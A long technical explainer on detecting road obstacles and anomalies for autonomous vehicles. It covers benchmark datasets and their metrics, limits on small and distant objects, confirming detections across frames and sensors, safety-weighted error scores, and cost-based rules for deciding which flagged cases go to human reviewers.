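| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacle track (2021) | Roads in Germany and Switzerland, in clear weather, snow and darkness | 327 | 388 objects of 31 kinds, including stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps |

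Lost and Found looks the largest of the real-world sets, but many of its frames show the same obstacle because they come from videos of only 12 scenes. Its labels are also public, which lets researchers tune a method to the test, while the test labels for Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan are private. The filtered version of Lost and Found leaves out children and bicycles, which the original counted as anomalies even though Cityscapes contains both.

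*DriveOSS* (October 2026), a newer dataset, tests anomaly detection in three dimensions. Its scenes include office chairs, backpacks, shopping carts, wooden boards and fallen signs, all physically present during recording. It also keeps detailed labels for the known classes, so researchers can check whether a detector that has improved at finding anomalies has become worse at finding cars and people.

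### What the scores measure

The false-alarm rate at 95% recall measures a detector's performance at a single threshold, while average precision summarises it across all thresholds. Both usually pool the pixels of all test images, so an object counts in proportion to its area.

Suppose a test contains one nearby obstacle of 40,000 pixels and twenty distant ones of 100 pixels each. A detector that finds only the nearby one has a pixel recall of 95.2%, although it missed 20 of the 21 objects. At twice the distance, an object covers about a quarter as many pixels, so distance alone can make an object almost irrelevant to the score.

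Object-level scores give every obstacle equal weight. For each obstacle, testers divide the area that the detector correctly marked by the combined area of the obstacle and any marked regions touching it. They adjust the calculation when a region covers several obstacles. If a detector marks 80 pixels of a 100-pixel obstacle and 20 pixels of road beside it, the overlap is 80 / 120, or 67%. The obstacle counts as found if the required overlap is 50%, but not if it is 70%. The summary score is the average F1, which is lowered by both missed obstacles and false regions, over required overlaps from 25% to 75%.

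A false-alarm rate is easier to judge when converted to an area. One percent of a two-megapixel image is 20,000 pixels, the area of a square about 141 pixels wide. On the obstacle track, the rate applies only to the road, which fills 39% of the image on average, so a rate of 0.07% is about 570 pixels per image, or a square about 24 pixels wide.

### Early and current results

In 2019, Blum and colleagues found that a detector based on the highest class probability had an average precision of 1.8% on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, compared with 0.3% for random guessing. The best method they tried reached 34%, with a false-alarm rate of 47% at 95% recall. The next table shows results on the other real-world datasets from 2021 onwards. "Maximized entropy" means training with pasted objects, and SynBoost combines reconstruction with uncertainty.

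| Test set | Method | Date | Average precision | False-alarm rate at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly track | Highest class probability | 2021 | 28.0% | 72.0% |
| | Maximized entropy | 2021 | 85.5% | 15.0% |
| | *LARAD* | July 2026 | 96.6% | 2.5% |
| Obstacle track | Highest class probability | 2021 | 15.7% | 16.6% |
| | Maximized entropy | 2021 | 85.1% | 0.8% |
| | MultiShiftSeg | 2024 | 95.3% | 0.07% |
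| | *LARAD* | July 2026 | 90.6% | 0.07% |
| Lost and Found, filtered | Highest class probability | 2021 | 30.1% | 33.2% |
| | SynBoost | 2021 | 81.8% | 4.6% |
| | PixOOD | March 2025 | 85.1% | 4.5% |

Detectors have improved greatly on both SegmentMeIfYouCan tracks. At 95% recall, the leading detectors on the obstacle track wrongly flag about a tenth as much road as the best method of 2021 did. On Lost and Found, however, the leader in the 2025 survey was barely ahead of SynBoost. Its false-alarm rate of 4.5% amounts to about 14,000 pixels per image, compared with 2,400 correctly flagged obstacle pixels. At that rate, six out of seven flagged pixels would be ordinary road (calculated from the published averages).

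Small differences between leading methods mean little, because comparison tables give different scores for the same method. Shoeb and colleagues give RbA an average precision of 95.1% on the obstacle track, while *LARAD* gives it 91.8%. On the 60 images of RoadAnomaly, OoDDINO scores 95.2% in *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025) and 87.1% in *LARAD*.

Object-level scores rank the detectors differently. On the obstacle track, RbA has the highest average precision in the survey by Shoeb and colleagues, but its average F1 is only 57%. LR, which scores whole segments found by the general segmentation model SAM, has the best F1, at 78%. LR also has the best F1 on Lost and Found, 73%, but its false-alarm rate there is 100% at 95% recall. SAM masks an object only when prompted to segment that spot. Presumably LR gives more than 5% of the obstacle pixels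 its lowest score, so it can reach 95% recall only by flagging the entire road.

### What detectors still get wrong

Small objects remain the hardest to detect. *LARAD* reaches an average precision of 98% on the pasted objects in Fishyscapes Static but only 78% on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, and attributes the lower score to very small, isolated obstacles. Pasted objects may also be easier to detect because they resemble those used in training, which is why Shoeb and colleagues left Fishyscapes Static out of their survey.

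Size matters because an object can span few pixels at the distance where a car must start braking. If a camera has a focal length of 2,000 pixels, an object half a metre wide spans roughly 2,000 × 0.5 / distance in metres, which is 50 pixels at 20 metres and 10 at 100 metres. A car travelling at 30 m/s and braking at 7 m/s² needs about 64 metres to stop. At that distance the object is about 16 pixels wide, only slightly more than one PixOOD patch.

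Shrinking images to process them faster can make this worse. De Martino and colleagues ran PixOOD at 75 frames a second on a computer suitable for vehicles, but with images 640 pixels wide. Shrinking a frame from 2,048 pixels to that width would leave the distant object about 5 pixels across. Their average precision of 87% on Lost and Found comes from full-size frames. In their tests on railway images, reducing the width from 1,792 to 640 pixels cut the average precision of one version from 57% to 11%.

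Changes in light, weather or road surface can make the whole scene unfamiliar. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a network trained on daytime images but used at night. Embedding density, a method Blum and colleagues proposed, measures how common the network's internal outputs are in familiar scenes. When Chan and colleagues tested it on Lost and Found, which uses the same camera setup as Cityscapes, it reached an average precision of 62%. On the obstacle track, which has varied road surfaces, its average precision was 0.8%, and it reported 10,972 false regions at the 25% overlap requirement, about 34 per image.

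Newer methods handle the snow and darkness on that track much better. But Chan and colleagues excluded another 85 images of night scenes and extreme weather, such as snowstorms, from their experiments because the images differed so much from the training data. Neither the obstacle track nor Lost and Found includes rain. Known-class detectors also lose recall in bad weather, so they may not catch what an anomaly detector misses.

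Harmless but unfamiliar things cause false alarms even in good conditions. The failures shown in *LARAD* include a carriage and distant mountains flagged as anomalies. On the obstacle track, parts of the road that look different from the rest count as obstacle-free, so a detector loses precision if it flags a road marking or a manhole cover. The headline scores don't show how many false alarms such things cause.

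De Martino and colleagues first ran their Lost and Found test on the road area alone, then repeated it on the full frame, which contains many more unfamiliar things to flag. Average precision fell from 87% to 0.2%, close to random guessing, and the false-alarm rate at 95% recall rose from 1.8% to 70%. They attribute the worse results to false alarms off the road.

That result probably exaggerates the problem. Chan and colleagues report that the original dataset labels only the road and the obstacles, and so do Blum and colleagues, although De Martino and colleagues describe the labels as complete. Detecting any other unfamiliar object, such as a bin beside a house, would therefore count as a false alarm. Methods score far higher on Blum and colleagues' version, which labels the background and excludes any objects there that fall outside the known classes. A car can also ignore what lies off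 the road, but it has to work out where the road is. The standard test supplies the road's boundary, so it doesn't count obstacles that a car would miss by drawing that boundary wrongly.

### Whether such a detector could brake a car

Published scores do not show that an anomaly detector could safely trigger braking by itself. LR has the best object-level result on the obstacle track, an average F1 of 78%. If its misses and false regions were equally common, it would miss about 84 of the 388 obstacles and report about 84 false regions in 327 images. At 10 frames a second, that rate would produce two to three false regions every second.

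This calculation somewhat overstates both errors. The detector found some of the "missed" obstacles but outlined them badly, and some of the "false" regions partly cover a real obstacle. A system could also require a detection to persist over several frames before braking, but the tests use separate images, so they don't show how many false regions would persist.

The tests are also easier than driving because Chan and colleagues use the test images' labels to choose the threshold for the object-level scores, picking the value with the best pixel F1. A car has no such labels on the road. Shoeb and colleagues point out that some methods work only within a narrow range of thresholds. With those methods, a small error in the threshold could cause many more misses or false alarms than the benchmark reports.

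The tests also do not measure false alarms in ordinary driving, because they concentrate on scenes with obstacles. Testing a detector on an hour of motorway driving without obstacles would give a false-alarm rate that a manufacturer could compare with the harm from needless braking. Reporting results by distance in metres would show whether the detector finds an object early enough for the car to stop. Chan and colleagues warn that their benchmark cannot certify a detector as fit for the road.

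Correctly detecting an object doesn't determine how the car should respond. Shoeb and colleagues found little research on how these detections affect a car's planning. They note that a car needs to avoid an animal differently from lost cargo, and an anomaly score doesn't distinguish between the two.

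## From single detections to a decision to brake

A detector that raises two or three false alarms a second can still be useful if later stages discard most of them before the car brakes. Those stages can wait for more frames, compare several sensors, or begin with a mild response. Each of these methods changes the balance between misses and false alarms, and some use up time the car needs to stop.

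### Waiting for more frames

Suppose a detector finds a real obstacle in 90% of frames and raises a false alarm in 1% of empty ones. If frames were independent, the car could multiply these probabilities over three frames.

| Rule | Real obstacle confirmed | False alarm confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| One frame is enough | 90% | 1% |
| Three frames in a row | 72.9% | 0.0001% (one in a million) |
| Any two of three frames | 97.2% | 0.03% |

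The two-of-three rule produces fewer misses and fewer false alarms than a single frame because it uses more evidence. The strictest rule's 72.9% detection rate covers only the first three frames. If the obstacle stays in view, the detector gets further chances, so many of the misses become late detections. Three detections in a row take 3.7 frames on average.

At 10 frames a second, waiting for two more frames takes 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 20 m/s covers 4 metres. Braking at 7 m/s², the car needs about 29 metres to stop. If it starts braking 4 metres too late, it hits the obstacle at √(2 × 7 × 4), or about 7.5 m/s (17 mph). The car can wait longer when the obstacle is farther away. It has about 35 frames before it must brake for an obstacle 100 metres ahead, and three for one 35 metres ahead.

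Errors tend to persist across successive frames, sometimes for many seconds. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases from recorded drives. One system reported a nonexistent object ahead for 19 seconds, and another failed to detect a real car in its own lane for about 16 seconds. No practical rule based on consecutive frames would have corrected either error.

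The calculation is wrong if even a few errors persist from frame to frame. If a tenth of the false-alarm frames have a persistent cause, such as the shadow of a bridge, about 0.1% of three-frame sequences will be false throughout, a thousand times the rate for independent frames. If the detector never recognises 5% of obstacles while they are in view, no number of frames will raise its recall above 95%. Confirmation removes flicker, but a manufacturer needs to test on continuous video to find out how much of its detector's error is flicker.

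### Combining sensors

A second sensor can supply different evidence at the same moment, so the car doesn't have to wait. If two sensors each have 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, and their errors are independent, a car that brakes when either one reports an obstacle has 99% recall and a false-alarm rate of almost 2%. A car that brakes only when both report one has 81% recall and a 0.01% false-alarm rate.

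The cost ratio λ determines which rule is better. A report from one of these sensors is 90 times as likely with an obstacle as without one (0.90 / 0.01), and the absence of a report is about a tenth as likely (0.10 / 0.99). When the sensors disagree, the combined likelihood ratio is therefore about 9. If one case in 10,000 is a hazard, the cost rule requires a ratio of at least about 10 for braking at λ = 1,000 and about 5 at λ = 2,000. The car should therefore brake only when both sensors report an obstacle at λ = 1,000, but when either does at λ = 2,000.

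As with frames, shared causes of error weaken both rules. Fog dims the camera image and shortens the range of lidar, so both sensors may miss the same obstacle.

Many current systems merge the sensor data inside one network instead of comparing finished reports. Kaul and colleagues tested one such system, BEVFusion, which combines lidar and cameras, on nuScenes, a dataset of drives in Boston and Singapore. They counted each error once, however many frames it lasted. BEVFusion reported 3,440 cars that weren't there, compared with 40,172 for the lidar-only detector CenterPoint, but it missed more real cars, 3,865 against 3,554. This looks like the effect of requiring the sensors to agree, but part of it may come from the threshold. They used a score threshold of 0.1 for every detector, which gives each a different balance between false alarms and misses.

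A system that knows which sensor has failed can do better than a fixed rule. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes a case where a camera error causes the system to misjudge another vehicle's speed while the radar works correctly. Once a monitor has identified the camera as the cause, the system could estimate the speed from the radar alone, but it is difficult to build a monitor that identifies the right sensor.

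### Slowing first and braking hard later

A car can slow gently when it first detects a possible obstacle and brake hard only if the evidence gets stronger, which makes most false alarms less harmful.

Suppose a car at 20 m/s detects a doubtful shape 60 metres ahead. If it slows at 2 m/s² for one second, it will be travelling at 18 m/s with 41 metres left, and can hold that speed for another second before it must brake at 7 m/s². Had it kept its original speed for that first second, it would have only 0.57 seconds left before it had to brake. Slowing early therefore gives it about four more frames in which to confirm the obstacle. If the shape turns out to be a shadow, the car has lost 2 m/s, and a driver behind who reacts 1.5 seconds later has lost 3 metres of the gap, compared with 21 metres if the car had braked hard for two seconds.

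Having a mild response available also changes the best thresholds. In the following invented example, the car has three options, and p is the probability that the obstacle is real.

| Response | Cost of responding | Further cost if the obstacle is real | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000p |
| Gentle slowing | 1 | 400 | 1 + 400p |
| Hard braking | 50 | 10 | 50 + 10p |

If the car can only continue or brake hard, it should brake hard once p reaches about 5%. If it can also slow gently, it should start slowing at 0.17% and brake hard only from about 12.6%. With this third option, the car reacts to more real obstacles and brakes hard for fewer false ones. The benefit depends on distance, because an obstacle that first appears 25 metres ahead leaves no time to slow gently first.

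This approach slows the car while the system is still checking the hazard, whereas Uber's system suppressed braking in Tempe. It also fits the US braking standard, whose false-alarm tests allow gentle braking.

### A separate layer that only looks for obstacles

When the main detector never reports an obstacle, confirmation and gentle slowing can't help, but an independent safety layer can if it fails for different reasons than the detector does.

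*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proposes a safety layer whose limits engineers can calculate in advance. The main driving software uses neural networks, while the safety layer uses Depth Clustering, a geometric method that works on lidar points without training. It follows the points outward from the road in front of the car. Neighbouring points lie at nearly the same height on level road but rise steeply on an obstacle. The method marks an obstacle where the slope changes by more than 10 degrees. It doesn't identify the object, because the car only needs to know which parts of the road are blocked to avoid a collision.

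The layer then works as follows:

1. It compares its own obstacles with the objects that the main detector reported.
2. For any obstacle that those objects don't cover, it calculates whether the obstacle and the car could meet before the car is able to stop.
3. If they could, it overrides the main software and applies the emergency brake.

The guarantee holds only below a certain speed, which depends on the range at which the lidar is sure to reveal an obstacle of a given height:

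highest safe speed = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

Here a is the car's deceleration, L the computing delay, and D the distance available for stopping. In their simulation, with a = 7.5 m/s², L = 0.01 seconds and the rear of a saloon car as the obstacle, the limit on the car's speed was 17.71 m/s (40 mph). That speed gives a stopping distance of only about 21 metres, although the simulated lidar had a range of 100 metres. The lidar's beams spread out with distance, so at long range too few are certain to hit an object that low.

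Bansal and colleagues tested the obstacle detection on 16 clear-weather scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset. Of 93,030 labelled obstacles at a suitable distance, 7,565 posed a collision risk. An automatic check matched 7,402 of these, and the researchers inspected the other 163 by hand. They attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to an obstacle that the method had split into several boxes, leaving no real misses. The result is encouraging, but the 7,565 labels come from only 16 scenes and include the same objects many times, so they aren't enough to establish a very low miss rate.

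In 2,400 simulated runs, the researchers compared the full system with a car that braked from the first moment. When they made the system's main detector miss a stationary vehicle, the two had the same outcomes at starting speeds below the limit. Above the limit, the full system had more collisions than the car that braked from the first moment.

The guarantee covers obstacles that reach the chosen height and are stationary or moving away. With the Waymo lidar, the minimum height stayed below half a metre out to 75 metres. A tyre lying flat is much lower than that, so the layer might not find it until the car was close. Bansal and colleagues estimate that haze cuts lidar range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth, so the safe speed would have to fall accordingly.

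Like the rule of acting on either sensor, this layer adds its own false alarms to those of the main system. They could also be the most harmful kind, because the layer responds with emergency braking. Smoke, dust and fog can reflect lidar beams and create false returns. The mathematical analysis proves when the layer will detect an obstacle, but leaves out the steps that reduce false alarms.

### Weighting errors by their consequences

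Most detection scores count a missed car behind a wall the same as one straight ahead, so they can't show whether any of these later stages makes driving safer. One simple remedy is to count only objects the car might soon hit.

In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2022) calculated that a car travelling at 30 km/h needs up to 22 metres to stop, including safety margins. They treated clearly visible pedestrians within that distance as critical. Only 348 of the 2,549 pedestrians in their test set met this definition. They also distinguished "ghost detections", which are false alarms with no pedestrian nearby, from boxes that fitted a real pedestrian badly.

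These changes affected the ranking of detectors. One network, MDLA-UP-34, came second of four on the usual score but last when the researchers counted only critical pedestrians and ghost detections. Some of the differences were within the variation between training runs. Weighting by distance alone still gives a pedestrian walking away from the road the same weight as one stepping into it.

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, introduced a score based on what the car would do. They trained a planner, a network that predicts where a car will go, on 1.2 million trajectories from nuScenes. Given the surrounding objects, it outputs the probability of each position at intervals over about four seconds. The researchers run it once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, then compare the two predictions:

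PKL = sum over future times and positions of P × ln(P / Q)

P is the probability the planner assigns to a position given the true objects, and Q is the probability it assigns given the detected ones. Perfect detection gives a score of zero. As a simplified example, suppose that, given the true objects, the planner assigns a 90% chance to driving on and 10% to stopping. If a false detection in the lane reverses those probabilities, the score is 1.76. If a false detection in a car park changes them only to 88% and 12%, the score is 0.002.

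Missing a nearby or fast vehicle raised the PKL score more than missing a distant or slow one, even though nobody had specified which errors were dangerous. The worst detection Philion and colleagues found in a leading system was of a nonexistent object directly ahead, which made the planner predict a stop. They also showed people pairs of flawed detections that PKL and the standard nuScenes score ranked differently. In 730 responses covering 75 scenes, people agreed with PKL 79% of the time. This supports PKL over the standard score, but the participants were online workers, and the researchers doubted that all of them understood the task.

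A perception error can change the plan a lot without being dangerous. Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, compare a wide detour around a phantom traffic cone with a slight swerve that hits a cone. PKL may rate the detour as the worse error, though the collision is worse. They instead measure how an error changes the planner's own costs for each action.

In one of Li and Yang's examples, the penalty is 10 for hitting a cone and 5 for braking hard, so the car should brake when a collision is more than 50% likely. The cone is actually beside the car's path, but the detector places it in front, and the car brakes needlessly. Li and Yang separate the part of the detector's error that affects the choice between driving on and braking from the part that doesn't. In this example, only a third of the error affects the choice. The method measures harm better than PKL if the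 planner's penalties are sensible, but if the penalty for hitting pedestrians is too low, missing them will also look harmless.

*Validation of Safety Metrics for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (Rønnestad, Ceccarelli and Montecchi, 2024) compared PKL with a score that Ceccarelli had helped develop, which weights objects by distance, direction and time to collision. The two agreed only weakly on unaltered detections, with a rank correlation of 0.32 (1 would mean identical rankings). PKL reacted more strongly to added phantoms, and the other score to added misses.

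PKL can be wrong about the errors that matter most. In one scene, a detector received a near-perfect PKL of 0.68 despite reporting two phantom objects almost directly in front of the car. For another detector, deleting the nearest real car improved the score from 3.67 to 3.31. Rønnestad and colleagues recommend using both measures.

### What could collide in the worst case

Perception zones mark where an object could become dangerous, so testers don't need a planner. *Interaction-Dynamics-Aware Perception Zones for Obstacle Detection Safety Evaluation* (Topan, Leung and colleagues, 2022) calculates a "safety zone" using Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory for finding which combinations of position and speed could lead to a collision, given how both vehicles might move. Testers then count errors only for objects inside the zone.

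Whether a car needs to brake for an object depends on the object's movement as well as its distance. In a simplified calculation, a car at 20 m/s that brakes at 7 m/s² takes 2.9 seconds and 29 metres to stop, so it would stop before reaching a parked car 50 metres ahead. An oncoming car at 15 m/s would cover another 43 metres in that time, so a 50-metre gap would be too short.

Other versions set the boundary differently. *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) describes one that uses a map and assumes the car stays in its lane. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses the safe distances defined by Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules, and accounts for how long the system takes to detect an object.

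However, a dangerous scene doesn't always contain a dangerous perception error. In one test in *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, a reachability method estimated a high risk because another vehicle was making a risky manoeuvre. The system had detected that vehicle correctly, and the error it did make added little risk.

### How much braking each error would cause

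Kaul and colleagues express the consequences in physical units, with separate measures for phantoms and misses. For a phantom, they first calculate the braking needed in each frame to avoid hitting it:

required braking = (v − u)² / (2 × (R − (v − u) × t))

Here v is the car's speed, u the phantom's speed, R the distance between them, and t the reaction time, set at 0.3 seconds. A car travelling at 8 m/s would need to brake at about 1.4 m/s² for a stationary phantom 25 metres ahead. The speed lost is the average required braking multiplied by the phantom's duration. For a missed object, the measure is the hardest braking required at any moment while it was undetected.

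The phantom that lasted 19 seconds never required braking harder than 1.6 m/s², but the total speed reduction came to 7.2 m/s (16 mph), nearly all of the car's speed. A score based on single frames would have rated it as mild. The missed car in the other recording required at most 2.4 m/s², which is ordinary braking.

The table gives the results for cars in nuScenes. A miss counts as critical if it requires braking of at least 4 m/s², and a phantom detection counts as critical if it reduces speed by at least 2.5 m/s.

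| System | Missed cars | Critical misses | Phantom cars | Critical phantoms | Total speed lost to phantoms (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB3DMOT (lidar) | 3,252 | 696 | 36,239 | 4,816 | 60,242 |
| CenterPoint (lidar) | 3,554 | 764 | 40,172 | 3,468 | 39,955 |
| BEVFusion (lidar and cameras) | 3,865 | 919 | 3,440 | 454 | 4,723 |

AB3DMOT produced fewer phantoms than CenterPoint, but its phantoms caused a greater total loss of speed because they lasted longer or required harder braking. On a second dataset, Argoverse 2, the order of the two was reversed.

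Across both datasets, 65% to 93% of errors fell below the chosen thresholds. The true share of harmless errors is probably higher. About 90% of the critical missed cars in nuScenes were outside the car's path, typically more than 20 metres to the side. Roughly 2% of all missed cars were therefore both critical and in the path (calculated from the published figures).

The number of critical errors depends heavily on how the researchers decide which objects could collide with the car. Their main filter includes anything that could reach the car within five seconds by accelerating or turning. A stricter filter follows only one predicted path for each vehicle. Across cars and trucks in nuScenes, switching to the stricter filter reduced critical misses from 2,946 to 47 and critical phantoms from 12,562 to 99. The share of misses counted as critical fell from 23% to 0.4%. Neither percentage is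 a reliable estimate of danger, because the main filter ignores lanes and barriers and the stricter one may overlook collisions that a later turn would cause.

These calculations depend on assumptions about how the car responds. PKL uses a planner that imitates recorded drivers, and it is calculated as if other road users don't react during the prediction. Kaul and colleagues use no planner and assume that the car would brake just enough for every phantom, whereas a real system might ignore a phantom until a second sensor confirmed it. They also calculate each frame's braking from the recorded speed, as if the car hadn't already slowed for the phantom. The largest total was 200 m/s (about 450 mph), far above a road car's top speed.

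The assumption can make a miss look less serious than it is. The car in the 16-second recording slowed down and stopped behind the vehicle that the tested detector had missed, so its driver, human or automated, had presumably noticed it. A car relying on that detector might have kept going and needed much harder braking. Steering can also prevent a collision. In one scene, a missed car directly ahead required the maximum braking of 10 m/s², but a gentle lane change would have been enough if the next lane was free.

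Kaul and colleagues recommend their measures for finding failures worth examining, but warn against using them to certify that a system is safe. To confirm which high-scoring errors were dangerous, someone would still have to review them or run a simulation in which the car responds to its own errors.

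## Using a detector to choose the cases people check

An anomaly detector that is too noisy to trigger a car's brakes can still help people decide which recordings to check. When hazards are rare, most recordings contain none, and even a noisy detector can discard nearly all of them. A false alarm then takes up only a few seconds of a reviewer's time. A missed hazard is as serious as before, because nobody looks at the recordings the detector discards.

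### One million clips

Suppose a company has recorded a million short clips, 1,000 of which show an anomaly on the road. Its detector has 95% recall and raises a false alarm on 2% of the other clips. These figures are invented.

| | Anomaly | No anomaly | All clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and sent to a person | 950 | 19,980 | 20,930 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 979,020 | 979,070 |
| All clips | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

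An anomaly appears in 4.5% of the flagged clips, so a car that braked for every flag would brake unnecessarily 21 times out of 22. The detector is still useful for choosing which clips people check, because it flags only 2.1% of them. At ten seconds a clip, checking those takes 58 hours, compared with 2,778 hours for the full set. People would find 950 anomalies in the 20,930 flagged clips, but only about 21 in the same number of clips chosen at random.

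People make mistakes too. If the reviewers recognise 90% of the anomalies they are shown, they find 855 of the original 1,000, and overall recall is 85.5%:

overall recall = detector's recall × reviewers' recall on flagged clips

The detector misses 50 anomalies and the reviewers miss another 95, for a total of 145. But the reviewers also reduce the number of false alarms by rejecting harmless clips. If they wrongly accept 1% of these clips, the final list has 855 real anomalies and about 200 false ones, a precision of 81%.

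The formula requires the reviewers' recall on flagged clips, which may differ from their recall on anomalies in general. A detector may flag mostly conspicuous objects, which people also spot easily. Reviewers may also work differently when one clip in 22 contains an anomaly than when one in 1,000 does.

Suppose the company lowers the detector's threshold to find more anomalies, raising its recall to 98% and its false-alarm rate to 6%. Reviewers would have to check about 40,000 more clips to find 27 more anomalies. If a second person instead rechecked the roughly 20,000 clips that the first had rejected, and recognised 90% of the anomalies among them, the company would find about 86 more anomalies with half as many extra checks. The real gain would be smaller because two people often overlook the same things, but lowering the threshold still isn't always the best way to find more anomalies.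 Neither reviewer would see the 50 anomalies that the detector discarded, so the company has to look for those separately.

### Clear, review or act

When searching recordings, a company either discards a clip or sends it to a person. Some systems can also act without human review, as when a baggage scanner diverts a suspicious bag. The cost rule for two options extends to all three.

Suppose that a miss costs 1,000, a false alarm 10 and a review 1, and that acting on a real hazard costs nothing. If the probability of a hazard is p and the reviewer is always right, the expected costs are:

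clear: 1,000p

review: 1

act: 10 × (1 − p)

Reviewing costs less than clearing when p is above 0.1%, and less than acting when p is below 90%. The system should therefore send cases between those thresholds to the reviewer, clear those below, and act on those above. Without a reviewer, it would act when p is above about 1%. At that point clearing and acting both cost about 9.9, so a review that cost more than that would never be worthwhile.

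Now suppose that the reviewer misses a share m of the real hazards but never raises a false alarm. A review then costs 1 + 1,000mp, and the limits become:

review from p = 1 / (1,000 × (1 − m))

act from p = 9 / (10 + 1,000m)

| Real hazards the reviewer misses | Review from | Act at once from |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10% | 90% |
| 10% | 0.11% | 8.2% |
| 50% | 0.20% | 1.8% |
| 80% | 0.50% | 1.1% |
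| 90% | Never | 1.0% |

If the reviewer misses one hazard in ten, the lower probability limit for sending a case to review hardly changes, but the upper limit falls from 90% to about 8%. For a case with a 50% chance of being real, the expected loss is 5 if the system acts at once and 51 if it asks the reviewer, who may wrongly clear a real hazard. A designer who assumes that reviewers are perfect will therefore send them many probable hazards on which the system should have acted immediately.

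The upper limit is this low only because a false alarm costs little in the example. If a false alarm cost 500, as evacuating a building might, the upper limit for the same reviewer would be 83%. Of the flagged clips from the first example, 4.5% are real, which puts them in the middle range on average. About one in 20,000 of the discarded clips contains an anomaly, which is well below the lower limit.

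### From rejecting a case to deferring to a person

C. K. Chow published the basic form of this rule, now called Chow's reject rule, in 1970. It assigns a penalty of 1 to every error and a penalty of d to declining to decide. The classifier declines whenever its most probable class has a probability below 1 − d. With two classes and d = 0.1, it declines when each class has a probability between 10% and 90%. This range is symmetrical because both kinds of error carry the same penalty, whereas the three-way rule above accounts for a miss being 100 times as bad as a false alarm.

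Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every rejected case, however well the reviewer handles it. Learning to defer, a more recent approach, also takes the reviewer's likely mistakes into account. Researchers train a model on cases for which they have both the correct answer and a person's answer, so that it learns which cases people judge well. The system then defers a case only if the expected penalty is lower for the person's answer than for its own.

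For example, suppose a dim outline at night and an odd object in daylight each have a 5% chance of being a real hazard. Reviewers miss 40% of real hazards that look like the first and 2% of those that look like the second. With the costs above, acting on either one costs 9.5, while a review costs 21 for the outline and 2 for the object. The system should therefore act on the outline and send the object for review, even though both are equally likely to be hazards.

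Learning to defer needs more data than Chow's rule because the model has to learn how well people would do on cases the system normally handles alone, and people have to judge many of those cases for it to do so. People's performance can also change, so a model trained on an experienced team's answers in a quiet week may defer too often to a tired or newly hired team.

### When there are only so many reviewers

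A company often knows how many cases its staff can check before it knows how serious each error is. It can then rank the cases by score and set the threshold so that reviewers get as many as they can handle.

Extra false alarms can therefore cause misses. Suppose a million clips arrive every day and the team can check 20,930 of them. If fog doubles the false-alarm rate to 4% and leaves recall unchanged, the detector flags 40,910. If the company keeps its threshold, the queue grows by about 20,000 clips a day, and some real anomalies may wait so long that finding them no longer helps. If it raises the threshold to shorten the queue, it discards some real anomalies.

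A limit on review capacity also implies a price for finding one more anomaly. If the last clip the team reviews each day has a 2% chance of showing a real anomaly, finding one more would take about 50 reviews. The company could compare the cost of those reviews with the value of finding an anomaly to decide whether to hire more reviewers.

Which cases people should review first depends on what the system would do without a review. If it would clear every unreviewed case, reviewers should start with the most probable hazards. If it can also act by itself, they should start where a review saves the most. With a perfect reviewer and the costs used above, a review saves 1 when the probability of a hazard is 0.2%, 8.9 when it is 1% and 4 when it is 50%. A small team should therefore start with cases near 1%, where the system would otherwise switch from clearing to acting.

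Many review systems rank cases by uncertainty and start with those where the detector's estimated probability of an obstacle is closest to 50%. This order is best only if a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful. It also requires the detector to assign probabilities near 50% when it is wrong, which it often doesn't do for unfamiliar objects.

### Uncertain cases or unfamiliar ones

Tao and Jiang (2026), in *PAIRAUDIT*, studied how to choose cases for review in network security, where a detector may classify a new kind of attack as harmless with high confidence. A reviewer who starts with the least certain cases may never reach that attack. Ranking cases by novelty could move it up the list, but the detector isn't always wrong about unusual behaviour. For example, a shared server may connect to many infected machines and still be harmless.

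Every case that enters a fixed review budget displaces another. Tao and Jiang's method therefore tests a new ranking on a few cases before adopting it. With 3,000 cases and a budget of 300 reviews, it works roughly like this:

1. The method ranks cases by uncertainty and takes the top 300.
2. From the other 2,700, it picks the 100 whose predictions fit worst with those for connected machines, given what kind of machine each one is.
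3. It pairs each of these with one of 100 cases that it could drop from the original 300.
4. Reviewers check both members of about seven randomly chosen pairs.
5. If the new cases contain clearly more detector errors, the method swaps in the rest. If they contain clearly fewer, it keeps the original cases. Otherwise, reviewers check more pairs.

The trial uses part of the budget, because reviewers check both members of each pair, and each pair pushes one other case out of the original queue. In Tao and Jiang's experiments, the trial used about 5% of the budget on average. They report that, with the trial counted against the budget, the method still corrected more errors on average than uncertainty ranking in all four of their main tasks. They counted a corrected miss and a corrected false alarm equally, so the results don't show which ranking is better when misses are far more harmful.

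Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CHILD*, instead select cases near the detector's threshold for review, but only on the side where medical images look familiar. They chose this side because accepting an unfamiliar disease as a familiar one is the more dangerous error. Their system handles images one at a time and can send at most 5% of them to a physician. It stores each of the physician's answers and adjusts the scores of later images that look similar.

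On four sets of skin and tissue images, the average FPR95 fell from 72.63% to 60.26%. FPR95 here is probably the share of unfamiliar images the detector misses when it flags 5% of the familiar ones. If so, it still missed about three in five unfamiliar images.

The choice of cases explains only a small part of this gain, and most of it seems to come from reusing the answers. When the system picked images at random and used the answers in the same way, the rate was 62.52%. On one of the tissue sets, random selection did better, with a rate of 17.89% compared with 22.36%. The answers came from the datasets' labels, so the test didn't include any mistakes by physicians.

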